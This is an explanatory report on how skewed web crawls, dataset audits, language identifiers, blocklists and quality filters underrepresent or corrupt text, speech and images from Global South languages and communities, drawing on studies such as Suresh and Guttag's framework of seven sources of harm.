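# How flawed and unrepresentative training data harms AI users in the Global South

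## How AI systems learn from data, and what "bias" and "Global South" mean

AI systems such as chatbots, speech recognisers and credit-scoring programs learn from examples. Programmers feed a program a large body of text, images, speech or records, called the *training data*, and the program adjusts itself until its output fits the patterns there. It does this without being given written rules for tasks such as translating a sentence or judging a loan application. The system makes more mistakes with peoples, languages and countries that its data barely cover. If the data record past discrimination as plain fact, the system tends to repeat it. Web pages also contain a good deal of abuse, which a model trained on them can reproduce.

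Most experts agree that current AI systems perform worse in languages with much less digital presence than English, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which was written by more than 100 independent experts. Specialists disagree about what causes this gap and whom it harms.

### From collection to use

Data enter a large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, at several stages. Developers first *collect* material, mostly by copying huge amounts from the internet. They *clean* it by deleting duplicates, harmful pages and whatever their filters rate as poor. In *pretraining*, the stage that takes the most data and computing power, the model picks up grammar and facts by learning to predict this material piece by piece. In *post-training*, developers use example answers and human judgments to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.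 They *test* it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Then people *use* it, and their feedback may shape the next version.

A program that scores loan applications is built more simply. A bank takes a table of past cases and their outcomes, trains a model on most of them, and tests it on the rest.

Outsiders can see little of the data and methods that developers use to train AI systems. Some developers publish theirs, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes openness about training data as limited and inconsistent. Researchers therefore often work from public copies of the web, or infer what a model's training data probably lacked from the mistakes the model makes.

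### Seven places where harm can start

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2021), Suresh and Guttag argue that "the data are biased", a common explanation for why a system treats some group badly, is too vague to help anybody fix the problem. They instead classify sources of harm by the stage at which things go wrong. They list seven: historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, learning, evaluation and deployment bias. An earlier version of the paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, has all of these except learning bias. An imaginary chatbot that gives crop advice in rural Kenya could suffer from all seven.

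*Historical bias* arises when data accurately reflect an unfair world. For example, if farm records correctly show that men hold most of the land titles, a chatbot trained on them may address every farmer as a man and assume that a woman asking about a loan is asking on her husband's behalf.

*Representation bias* arises when the data contain too few or poor examples of some group. The developers may have gathered text about American farms and then released the chatbot in Kenya. Or they may have gathered Kenyan text through a smartphone app, which misses people without smartphones. Even a sample that matches the population can contain too little data about a small group. In an example from Suresh and Guttag, pregnant people make up 5% of a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40. That share matches the population, but the model still has less data about them than about other adults.

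*Measurement bias* occurs when the recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the one that matters, and a worse stand-in for some groups than for others. Suppose the developers judge which advice worked by how many tonnes farmers sold to registered buyers. A family that eats its maize or sells it at the roadside then looks like a family whose harvest failed, and the chatbot learns that whatever they did was wrong.

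*Aggregation bias* comes from fitting one model to groups that need different ones. Advice to plant at the first rains may suit one district but lead to crop failure in another, and a model that averages over highland and dryland farms may give advice that suits neither. Balancing the data does not fix this. Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose diabetes. Its levels differ in complex ways across ethnic groups and sexes, so a single model is unlikely to be best for any group, even if the data represent all of them equally.

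*Learning bias* arises when choices made in training widen an existing gap. A team that wants its chatbot to run on a cheap phone will shrink the model, but Suresh and Guttag cite findings that compact models stay accurate on what is frequent in the data and lose accuracy on what is rare. In the Kenyan case, shrinking the model makes the chatbot affordable but may also make it worse at answering the questions its users ask.

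*Evaluation bias* occurs when a system is tested under conditions that differ from those in which people use it. A team that tests the chatbot in English, on questions about American maize, and reports one average score will not notice that it fails in Kiswahili. Most languages have no standard test. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) looked for 8,168 languages in nine multilingual benchmarks and found 210 of them.

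*Deployment bias*, finally, arises when people use a system for something other than its intended purpose. The developers may have meant the chatbot as a reference for trained agricultural advisers, who would catch a bad answer. A farmer using it alone may not catch it, and a lender might start treating its harvest estimates as credit scores. Similarly, judges in some American courts can use scores built to predict reoffending to help decide the length of a sentence.

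### What kind of harm

Suresh and Guttag use a distinction that Solon Barocas and colleagues drew between two kinds of harm. *Allocative harm* occurs when a system wrongly withholds a good such as a loan, a job or a treatment. *Representational harm* comes from how a system portrays a group, for example by stereotyping it or leaving it out. A herder suffers allocative harm if the lender's software turns her down because it misreads her income, and representational harm if the chatbot describes her people as backward, even if she never applies for a loan.

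A single output can cause both allocative and representational harm. The earlier paper by Suresh and Guttag discusses a search engine that showed advertisements about criminal records disproportionately often when people searched for African American names. If a lender sees such an advertisement and refuses the applicant a loan, the harm is allocative. Even if no lender sees it, the advertisement spreads a stereotype, which is a representational harm. Allocative harm gets more attention, partly because it is easier to measure, for example by counting refused loans.

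Wrong answers don't fit this scheme well. A farmer who loses a season's crop to bad advice has suffered a material loss, though nobody withheld anything from her or insulted her. Such errors should still be included, because much of the evidence about language models concerns them.

### Two faults that share the name "biased data"

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two meanings of "biased data". The first, *statistical bias*, is when data misdescribe the world because the sample leaves people out or the measurements are inaccurate. It includes both representation bias and measurement bias. The second, *societal bias*, is when data accurately describe an unjust world, which is close to what Suresh and Guttag call historical bias.

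Mitchell and colleagues use crime as a test case. Arrests are a poor measure of crime where police arrest some groups more readily than others. Measuring crime perfectly would remove this statistical fault, but they argue that the data would still carry societal bias, because crime rates reflect the society they come from, including how it defines a crime.

The difference determines which repairs can work. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with a story about two colleagues. One builds a model that detects heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. The other builds a model that predicts from résumés who will make a good lab technician, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. When the model gives women lower scores, he also adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes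 because the ratings themselves reflected prejudice against women.

Let X stand for the relevant facts about people and Y for the outcome of interest. A sampling step *s* picks some people out of the population. One measuring step, *r*, records X as X′, and another, *t*, records Y as Y′. Training then finds a function *f* that predicts Y′ from X′. Collecting more data changes only *s*, which helps if the fault is there, as with the heart attacks. If the fault is in *t*, as with the ratings, more records add more bad labels. If the fault is in X and Y themselves, more data will describe an unjust world more accurately. So anyone who proposes to fix a system by collecting more data is assuming, usually without saying so, that the measurements are sound.

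The remedies for representation bias and historical bias can conflict. Developers ordinarily correct representation bias by making the sample more like the population. To counter historical bias, Suresh and Guttag suggest that developers might deliberately over-sample or under-sample, so that the data no longer match the world. In 2018, women were 5% of the chief executives of the 500 largest American companies, and Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should reflect that. Google changed its results to show a higher share of women. No count of chief executives could have settled whether that was right, or what share to show instead. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) argues more generally that Mitchell and colleagues compare the world as it is with the world "as it should and could be" but never define the latter, and could not do so without a moral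 theory. Mitchell and colleagues accept that societal bias may have no technical solution.

After independence, Kenya kept Britain's language policies, with English as the official language in formal sectors and Kiswahili as the national language. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) attributes the dominance of these two languages in the country's digital and broadcast material to those policies. The 2010 constitution moved towards preserving the other languages, but funding did not follow. A collection of web pages with almost nothing in the smaller languages may therefore be quite an accurate record of what people in Kenya have published, even though it badly misrepresents how they talk. Whether the fault lies in the data or in the history behind them depends on which of these the developer meant to capture, and many developers probably never considered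 the question.

### What makes a language "low-resource"

A *low-resource language* is one with little usable digital text or speech, however many people speak it. Researchers apply the label loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi searched the titles and abstracts of 80,314 papers on language technology and found it applied to 1,073 languages, which have from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. They propose instead a score from 0 to 100 that combines a language's presence in text collections, models, benchmarks and translated texts with the number of its grammars and dictionaries. Nearly 74% of the world's languages score below 10.

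A language's number of speakers predicts its score only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.46, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Basque and Welsh score far higher than their size would suggest because institutions and communities have worked on them. Malay scores 24, although the index lists some 250 million speakers, partly because researchers file most of the relevant data under Indonesian. The score also counts whether a language is present in a resource, regardless of the material's quality. Massoud and Ahmadi describe it as a measure of how well technology could serve a language, so actual service may be considerably worse than the score suggests.

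Two languages with equally little data may need different kinds of help. Nigatu and colleagues read 150 papers and found that "low-resource" could refer to a language's political and economic standing, to its speakers, experts and devices, to its data and tools, or to how much say its speakers have in what gets built. They also compared languages that fall in the same class by amount of data. The lowest class includes Numma-guhooni, an endangered language of Kenya, and Warlpiri, an Aboriginal language of Australia that has four times as many speakers, a stable community and some software of its own. The next class up includes Cherokee, spoken in the United States, and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland. Only Cherokee is in danger of dying out, although it has better digital support than Kalaallisut.

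### What "Global South" covers

The usual definition of "Global South" follows the UN's trade and development body and covers Africa; Latin America and the Caribbean; Asia and the Middle East, except Israel, Japan and South Korea; and Oceania, except Australia and New Zealand. The grouping has little to do with the equator, since it includes Mexico and excludes Australia. *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?* (Radiya-Dixit and Christin, 2025) traces the phrase to the American activist Carl Oglesby, who used it in a 1969 essay against the Vietnam War. It became more common in the 1980s, after the German politician Willy Brandt drew a line between rich and poor countries based on income per head. Many people now prefer it to "Third World" and "developing countries" because they find it less insulting.

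Radiya-Dixit and Christin, who work at Stanford, doubt that "Global South" is much of an improvement. Their policy brief, *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy* (2025), draws on interviews with 20 people who work on the ethics of AI. It objects that the term lumps together countries with very different cultures and politics, serves as shorthand for being behind in technology and regulation, suggests that people there cannot understand AI, and casts their countries as a market for products from elsewhere. Many interviewees still use the term because editors and funders in the United States and Europe recognise it. The brief advises writers to name the region, country or community they mean, and warns that a substitute such as "Majority World" would soon pick up the same stereotypes.

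Twenty interviews, all in English and mostly with academics, cannot show what the phrase suggests to the general public. But the complaint that it lumps very different countries together can be supported without interviews. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, notes that the category includes countries as different as Barbados and Bhutan, or Malawi and Malaysia, and questions how much analysis it can support. In *What Is the Global South?*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2023) shares this doubt and calls the term misleading, but he expects politicians and journalists to keep using it for lack of another shorthand.

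Some scholars use "Global South" for marginalised people anywhere, including poor communities in rich countries. That usage is useful for some purposes, but if the term means "those whom the system treats worst", the Global South suffers most from flawed data by definition. Testing whether it does requires a definition based on places.

The term "Global South" tends to combine where people live, what language they use and how much money they have, but these often don't match. Spanish, Arabic and Mandarin are among the 20 best-resourced languages in the world, and most of their speakers live in countries usually counted as part of the Global South. Warlpiri and Cherokee have far fewer resources, but their speakers live in Australia and the United States, two of the world's richest countries. Within Nigeria, as Sarah Jilani remarks in the magazine *ArtReview*, a subsistence fisherman in the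 Niger Delta and a Lagos property tycoon have opposed interests. If the tycoon asks a chatbot about Nigerian law in English, its answers may be limited by a lack of information about Nigeria, but he has no language barrier and can pay for the best model on sale.

A study that finds worse answers for users in Kenya than for users in the United States has not shown why. The model may handle Kiswahili poorly, it may answer questions about Kenya poorly in any language, or the Kenyan users may have had a cheaper, weaker version. To separate these causes, researchers have to vary one and hold the other two fixed, for instance by asking the same model the same question about Kenya in English and in Kiswahili. Training on more Kiswahili text would help with the first problem but might not help with the other two.

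## Whose text, images and speech the training data contain

The leading AI laboratories do not publish their training data, so nobody outside them can say how much Kiswahili or Bengali text went into the newest chatbots, or how much of that text local people wrote. Public collections give only a rough picture, because a laboratory may also use licensed books, its own users' conversations or text from other models.

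The best-known collection is an archive of web pages from Common Crawl, an American nonprofit. Its November 2026 crawl contains 2.2 billion pages. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, cited by Common Crawl, found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive. The archive supplied more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. It is not publicly known how much the models of 2026 depend on it.

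### Languages on the web

A program labels each page in the Common Crawl archive with its main language. In the July 2026 crawl, it labelled 40.58% of pages as English, 1.35% as Turkish, 0.70% as Persian and 0.65% as Arabic, according to Common Crawl statistics reproduced in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026). *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists the shares of 30 languages in the March 2026 crawl next to their numbers of speakers.

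Dividing a language's share of pages in these figures by its speakers' share of the world's population measures how well the web covers it. A result of 1 means that the language has as many pages as its number of speakers would suggest. Tamil has about 85 million speakers, or 1.02% of the world's 8.3 billion people, but only 0.049% of the pages. Its result is 0.048, which means it has about a twentieth of its proportional share.

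How overrepresented English is depends on whether one counts only native speakers. The news site Rest of World estimates that they are just under 5% of the world's people, so English's 41.06% share is a little over 8 times theirs. Counting all of the about 1.5 billion people who speak English lowers the ratio to 2.3. The larger count is fairer for some purposes, since Indians and Nigerians read and write English pages too, but it also includes many people who would much rather ask a medical question in another language.

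Gujarati seems to be less well represented than Tamil. The only figures at hand come from Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, a page that software compiled from the August 2026 crawl and no person reviewed. It lists Gujarati as having 65.5 million native speakers and 0.0127% of pages, about a sixtieth of the share that would be proportional to its number of speakers. If that is right, English has roughly 500 times as many pages per native speaker as Gujarati.

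The same division for ten of the languages that Burkert and colleagues list, counting all speakers, gives:

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Share of pages ÷ share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 | 8.5 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049 | 5.4 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 3.7 |
| English | 1,500 | 41.06 | 2.3 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66 | 0.69 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
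| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 0.048 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 | 0.019 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Tigrinya | 10 | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Tamil has the same share of pages as Basque, although it has more than a hundred times as many speakers. In the September 2025 crawl, Welsh had a larger share (0.0094%) than Punjabi (0.0074%), which well over 100 million people speak (Vaughan, 2025, *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers*). Spanish, spoken mostly in the Global South, has a share of pages fairly close to its share of speakers.

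These are counts of pages, which differ in length, and the labelling program makes mistakes. Burkert and colleagues warn that it probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. But undercounting could fully explain Tamil's shortage only if the program missed about 19 of every 20 Tamil pages.

It is harder to tell whether Common Crawl resembles the web, because estimates of how much of the web is in English differ widely. *English@Web*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, puts English at only about 20% of web pages and calls the usual figures of 50% to 60% misinformation. It blames them on W3Techs, a firm that surveys websites and found English on 49.6% of them in July 2026. Part of the disagreement may come from whether a survey counts every language version of a multilingual site or just one. According to OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism*, about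 15% of websites have versions in several languages, five on average.

Common Crawl says that English is overrepresented in its archive. If OBDILCI is right, English's share of the archive is about twice its share of the web. Some of the missing text in other languages would then already be online, and a better crawler could find it. If W3Techs is closer, people would have to write or digitise much of that text first.

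### Places and publishers

Language is a weak guide to where a page comes from, because a page in English may come from Lagos or London. Common Crawl also sorts its pages by web address. In its 2026 crawls, addresses with European country endings such as .de made up 29.70% of pages, Asian ones 8.89%, South American ones 2.97% and African ones 0.61%. Almost a fifth of the world's people live in Africa. The African share rose from 0.03% in 2009 to 0.48% in 2019, and it has barely changed since 2024.

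This measure is crude because about 45% of the pages have addresses ending in .com or .net, which sites in any country can use. North America's measured share is only 1.59% because American sites rarely use .us. Many African businesses also choose .com, so the true African share is probably higher than 0.61%, though it is impossible to tell from the addresses by how much.

When a language has few web pages, a handful of publishers can supply a large part of them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measures how much of FineWeb-2, a cleaned multilingual collection of web text, comes from state media, including public broadcasters. State media supply 6.5% of its Amharic pages. Russian and Chinese state outlets also publish a great deal, but they supply only 1.0% of the Russian pages and 0.2% of the Chinese pages because the collection has so much other writing in those languages.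 A model that learns Amharic from this collection is therefore trained on an unusually large share of official news.

Even a language with plenty of text can lack the kinds needed for a given use. One public collection of Persian text contains 72.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). But Mortazavi and colleagues point out that news, blogs and web pages can dominate such collections, while clinical notes, contracts, private conversation and regional usage remain sparse. A developer building a medical assistant for Tehran would therefore learn little about whether suitable data exist from knowing that 0.70% of web pages are in Persian.

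### Datasets built for training

Developers also use datasets built for a specific purpose, such as questions with example answers or recordings with transcripts. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest audit of these datasets. It covers 3,916 public datasets from 1990 to 2024, of which 3,717 are text, 95 are speech and 104 are video. AI researchers traced each dataset by hand to its original sources, sometimes through a chain of websites and papers, and recorded its languages, its licence and the organisations that made it.

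Organisations in North America and Europe made the datasets that hold 93% of the text tokens and more than 60% of the hours of speech and video in an audit of AI training data. Organisations in Africa and South America account for less than 0.2% of the content in each medium. The text part of the audit covers only post-training data, so the 93% does not describe the web crawls used in pretraining.

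These datasets have grown to cover more than 600 languages and come from more than 60 countries. Longpre and colleagues tracked how evenly they are spread using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one party has everything. The coefficient has stayed above 0.7, with no significant improvement since 2013, as new data have been added for big languages as well as small ones.

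The *Corpus of Global Language Use* is a collection of web text sorted by country. An update raised its Hindi text from 27 million to 586 million words and its Urdu text from 10 million to 112 million, but the overrepresentation of certain regions grew worse. That may not matter to a Hindi speaker if 586 million words are enough for a given task, even though English has far more. Relative shares matter most when languages share one model's limited capacity, or when developers choose which languages to test.

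The audit stops in 2024 and covers only public datasets. The regional catalogues it lists as sources include Arabic, Indian and Southeast Asian ones but none for Africa or Latin America, so the figures for those continents may be somewhat too low. However, the omission would have to be very large to bring 0.2% close to a fair share.

Ready-made datasets are skewed towards English even more than the web is. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models, datasets purely in English make up 57.4% of the volume, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Spanish accounts for 4.4% of the web pages in Common Crawl but 0.2% of the volume on Hugging Face, and Arabic accounts for 0.7% of the pages and 0.2% of the volume. Another 35% of the Hugging Face volume is multilingual and includes some Spanish and Arabic, so these figures overstate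 the gap.

### Pictures

Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, tried to identify the countries that images in three large captioned collections came from. They took captions containing one of 20 common words, such as "house", "road" or "flag", and used a language model and a database of place names to work out the country. A second program removed images that did not show what the word named.

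Among the English captions that named a place, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0%, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. A country's share of these captions correlated closely with the size of its economy (rank correlation 0.82). More than half of all captions named no place, and the pictures they describe may come from a different mix of countries. The results may also not apply to image generators such as DALL·E and Imagen, whose makers do not release their training data.

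South America's share depends heavily on the caption language, and was 26.4% for Spanish captions. A developer who drops the Spanish captions therefore loses pictures of Peru and Colombia as well as Spanish text.

### Data about a people and data made by them

A dataset can represent a country even if nobody there helped make it. In *AtlasNLP*, Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) record separately which country each dataset represents and where its makers work. They used language models to extract 13,462 records from research papers on language technology, and checked samples by hand.

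Of 197 countries, 39 had no dataset that clearly represented them, and 121 had ten or fewer. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough records to compare, institutions in other countries had produced most of the datasets. Only 18.2% of the records named a country clearly enough to count, and data may exist for countries where these papers documented none.

Outsiders can do careful work, and a university's location is weak evidence of where its researchers grew up. But whoever builds a dataset chooses its topics, and builders abroad may choose the ones that interest foreigners. Basu and colleagues found that captions about Norway mostly concerned mountains, scenery and bridges, while those about Mexico often concerned police, the state and migrants. Adding more pictures of Mexico chosen in the same way would raise the country's share of the data without showing much more of how Mexicans live.

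### Whose judgments count

Human judgments enter the training data mostly in post-training. People write example answers or pick the better of two answers, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce answers like these. Their ideas of what is polite, helpful or offensive therefore shape how the chatbot behaves. Leading developers publish little about who these people are. Even a list of their nationalities would only partly show whose views the chatbot reflects, because a rater in Nairobi may have to apply rules written in California.

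Some languages have few such judgments. Mortazavi and colleagues report that Persian, for example, is short of preference data, the records of which answers people preferred. Developers can fill such gaps with text from existing models. Longpre and colleagues found that synthetic text was growing faster than any other source, and OpenAI's models produced much of it. The preferences of the people who rated ChatGPT's answers can thus spread into models that other companies build.

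Benchmarks used to test models also favor American usage. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, searched 11 text benchmarks for spellings, dates, times and units that differ between American and other usage. American forms made up between 62.4% and 94.4% of the matches. The highest figure is based on little text, because fewer than 8% of the questions in that benchmark contained any such form.

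Researchers rewrote correct answers to a reading test called DROP in other valid forms, for example by changing how a date was written. The share that the official scoring program accepted as exact matches fell from 100% to 33.3%. The sample was small, but it shows that a correct answer could get no credit because it puts the day before the month, as Indians and Kenyans often do. Although DROP is a benchmark and not training data, developers who use benchmarks to choose between versions of a model may end up favouring American forms.

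### Why the gaps exist

Lack of internet access explains only part of the gap. About 63% of people were online when Rest of World surveyed the languages of the web in 2023. But in the largest image collection that Basu and colleagues studied, a country's presence correlated much more strongly with its economic output (0.84) than with its number of internet users (0.34). Part of the reason may be that shops, hotels and estate agents put a lot of captioned pictures online.

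Much writing is also on paper. Old newspapers, school books and court records can enter a training set only after someone scans them and converts the images to text, which takes money and software that can read the script. Persian has a digital collection of 57,980 literary works going back to the ninth century because people did this work. Languages supported by smaller institutions may have many printed works that web crawlers can't collect because nobody has digitized them.

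Other languages are mainly spoken, so scanning would not help much, and they need recordings, preferably with transcripts. According to Longpre and colleagues, internet video has since 2018 replaced phone calls, audiobooks and specially made recordings of volunteers as the main source of speech data, with YouTube alone supplying nearly a million hours. That favours communities whose members upload a lot of video.

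Finally, many people write in a different language from the one they speak at home. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but accounts for 0.010% of web pages, which Burkert and colleagues attribute to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet. Kenya's language policies had a similar effect, as the previous section described, and in Senegal much official writing is in French although most people speak Wolof. A model may therefore learn a fair amount about Manila from English pages and still write poor Tagalog. Connecting more Filipinos to the internet would not change that if they kept writing in English.

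## How collecting and cleaning data removes or corrupts material from smaller groups

Developers discard most of the text from a web crawl before training a model on the rest. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that for GPT-3, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl and kept 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%. Nobody could read that much text, so developers use programs to filter it. These programs wrongly discard some people's writing more often than others', and much of the text they keep in small languages is mislabelled or badly translated.

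Suppose a nurse in Warri, a city in southern Nigeria, runs a web page where she answers questions about sexual health in Nigerian Pidgin mixed with some English. Her page may have to pass a language identifier, a list of banned words, a quality filter, a toxicity classifier and a program that removes duplicates. Developers use different combinations of these, in different orders.

### Language identification

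A language identifier labels a page or line of text with a language. Developers building an English model keep only the text labeled English, and those building a multilingual model sort the text by label. The identifiers commonly used on web crawls count short sequences of letters and compare the counts with those in sample texts of each language.

Automatic language identifiers work poorly for a language that resembles a much bigger one. Nigerian Pidgin shares many words with English, so an identifier may label a Pidgin page as English, and a collection labelled "Nigerian Pidgin" may fill up with ordinary English. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) reports many labelling errors in a crawl of about 100 billion documents for Google. Half of the text labelled Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, consisted of English sentences containing the word "essay" at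 least three times, because the letter sequences in that word are common in Oromo. Most of the text labelled Uyghur was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script. The identifier had been trained on those two languages only in Cyrillic script, so it applied the closest label it had.

Even a very accurate language identifier can fail on a rare language, because there are so many English pages. In a hypothetical crawl with 1 billion English pages and 20,000 pages in a small language, suppose the identifier recognises 95% of the small language's pages and mislabels just 1 in 10,000 English pages as that language. The small language's collection would then contain 19,000 correct pages and 100,000 English ones, so only 16% of it would be in the right language. A test with 20,000 pages of each language would not reveal the problem, because the identifier would mislabel only two English pages.

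Caswell and colleagues give the general formula. Let *x* be the language's share of all text, *r* the share of its text that the identifier finds, and *f* the share of all other text that wrongly gets its label. The correct share of the resulting collection is then

*xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*)

When *x* is tiny, even a very small *f* can ruin the collection. To keep nine-tenths of the imaginary collection correct, the identifier could mislabel only about 2 English pages in a million. The identifiers that Caswell and colleagues built averaged above 90% on ordinary tests, but when people checked the text crawled for many of the smaller languages, only about 5% of it was in the right language.

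Newer identifiers still do much worse on web text than on clean text. For *CommonLID* (2026), Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues recruited more than 80 people to label 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages and language varieties, then tested eight identifiers on them. GlotLID, which covers the most languages of the eight, had an average F1 score of 96.5 on professionally translated text but 68.6 on the web lines, counting only languages it supports. An F1 score of 100 means an identifier finds all of a language's text and never gives its label to anything else. The two tests cover different languages, which may explain part of the drop. In one error described in Common Crawl's blog post about the test, also titled *CommonLID* (2026), an identifier applied the label for Dagbani, a language of Ghana, to an English reference to an article on how Nigeria's states got their names.

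Identifiers probably perform worse in practice than they did on this test. Volunteers labelled text that existing identifiers had found, so the test lacks pages that identifiers never recognise. Some volunteers could label very little because the identifiers had found so few documents in their languages.

Using a large language model instead did not help. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues combined several tests and found that OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, nearly matched GlotLID on 76 widely supported languages but scored 66.6 against GlotLID's 90.6 on African languages. GlotLID's lead may be smaller on ordinary web pages, because the tests include Bible translations, which GlotLID was trained on for many of its languages.

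This step can also remove pages written in English. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page, worked out where many of them were based, and ran a page from each site through ten filters. One identifier removed English pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. This is partly because many Asian sites advertise products, and lists of product names don't look much like English sentences. But pages from Asia still got the lowest English scores after the researchers allowed for topic and length. Local names caused the identifiers to misjudge some of these pages, and others mixed English with another language, as the nurse does. The study probably understates the problem, because it included only pages that one identifier had already classified as English.

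### Blocklists

If the nurse's page gets an English label, the developer may next check it against a blocklist and discard the whole page if it contains any listed word. Google used a blocklist to build C4, a collection of English text from Common Crawl. The list came from a project to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. It includes the word "sex", so this filter would discard the nurse's page.

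Dodge and colleagues examined 100,000 of the pages that this blocklist removed from C4. Only 31% belonged to groups of pages that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The researchers also used a program trained on American tweets to sort pages by dialect. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English.

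These dialect figures are rough. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American Language to check C4 pages that the same program had assigned to the dialect. They found features of the dialect in only 23% to 45% of the pages, and the share was lowest where the program's confidence was highest. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. Part of the 42% therefore probably reflects the loss of pages *about* hip-hop, whoever wrote them.

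### Quality filters

A quality filter scores each page by how closely it resembles text that the developers consider good. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3. They trained a simple classifier to tell good text from ordinary text by its words. The examples of good text came in equal amounts from Wikipedia, books, and web pages that were popular on Reddit, many of which were British and American news. The examples of ordinary text were random web pages. A page scores well if its wording is like that of Wikipedia, books and news, whether or not the page is true or useful.

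The researchers ran the filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from bigger schools and from richer, better-educated, more urban areas tended to score higher. Among opinion pieces, those about presidential politics scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The filter's scores did not match other measures of quality, such as ratings of how factual a news source is or whether a book had won a prize.

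These results come from one country and an old filter. Still, the nurse's page would probably score badly because she addresses her readers directly and writes in a language that is rare in books and on Wikipedia.

Lucy and colleagues found that quality filters responded more to a page's topic than to where it came from. Filters trained on pages that Reddit or Wikipedia links to kept many news sites and removed many pages about homes and cleaning services. Lucy and colleagues also found no significant relationship between a country's filter scores and the size of its economy, which is evidence that filters do not simply favour rich countries. But they studied only English pages, so the result does not cover people who write in other languages.

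Deas and colleagues tested 16 more recent filters for language, toxicity and quality. Thirteen gave lower scores to web pages classed as African American Language than to pages classed as White Mainstream English, and so were more likely to remove them. This evidence concerns a group in the United States and relies on the same error-prone dialect program. It may have some bearing on Nigeria, because one of the song lyrics classed as African American Language appears to be in Nigerian Pidgin, but it would take a separate test to show whether the filters also score Pidgin lower.

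Deas and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of sources may have more influence than filters on how much African American English gets into training data. Most of the 16 filters scored transcripts of everyday African American speech higher than tweets or hip-hop lyrics, but few such transcripts are online.

### Toxicity filters and duplicates

A toxicity classifier scores text for abusive or hateful content, and the developer discards whatever scores above a chosen limit. Deas and colleagues found that toxicity filters, among others, scored African American Language less favourably. The nurse's page could fail this filter too if the classifier treats plain words for body parts as obscene.

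Finally, a program looks for repeated text and keeps one copy, so that a model doesn't train on the same privacy notice thousands of times. If a larger health site has copied the nurse's answers, the program may delete her page and keep the larger site's copy. Lucy and colleagues mention this step but did not test it, so there is less evidence about who loses from it. The program usually misses an article that someone has machine-translated into 30 languages, because the versions have few words in common.

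### Pictures with captions

Useless captions are common on the web, so some developers filter pictures with CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture and its caption into two lists of numbers. They keep the pair if the lists are similar enough. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied this filter in DataComp, a public project that used it to keep the best-matching 30% of its pictures.

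The filter kept 48% of the pictures with English captions. Since these were 35.5% of the sample, it must have kept only about 20% of the others and raised the English share to about 57%. One likely reason is that OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions. The filter also removed more pictures from websites with non-Western country addresses than from Western ones. Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", because groups already scarce in the raw data often lost a larger share of their data.

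The filter may not be the only cause, since websites in some countries may have better captions than those in others. The gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller among English captions and sometimes disappeared. Developers trained Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, on a collection filtered in this way. The public does not know how the makers of the leading image generators filter their data now.

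### What is left in small languages

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell et al., 2021) examined the text that remained after collection and cleaning. Its 51 volunteers read up to 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections in five public datasets. They found no usable sentences in 15 of the collections and judged less than half of the text usable in 87. Collections in African languages were among the worst. In mC4, Google's multilingual version of C4, much of the text labelled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. In another dataset, more than 10% of the sampled text in each of 11 languages was pornographic.

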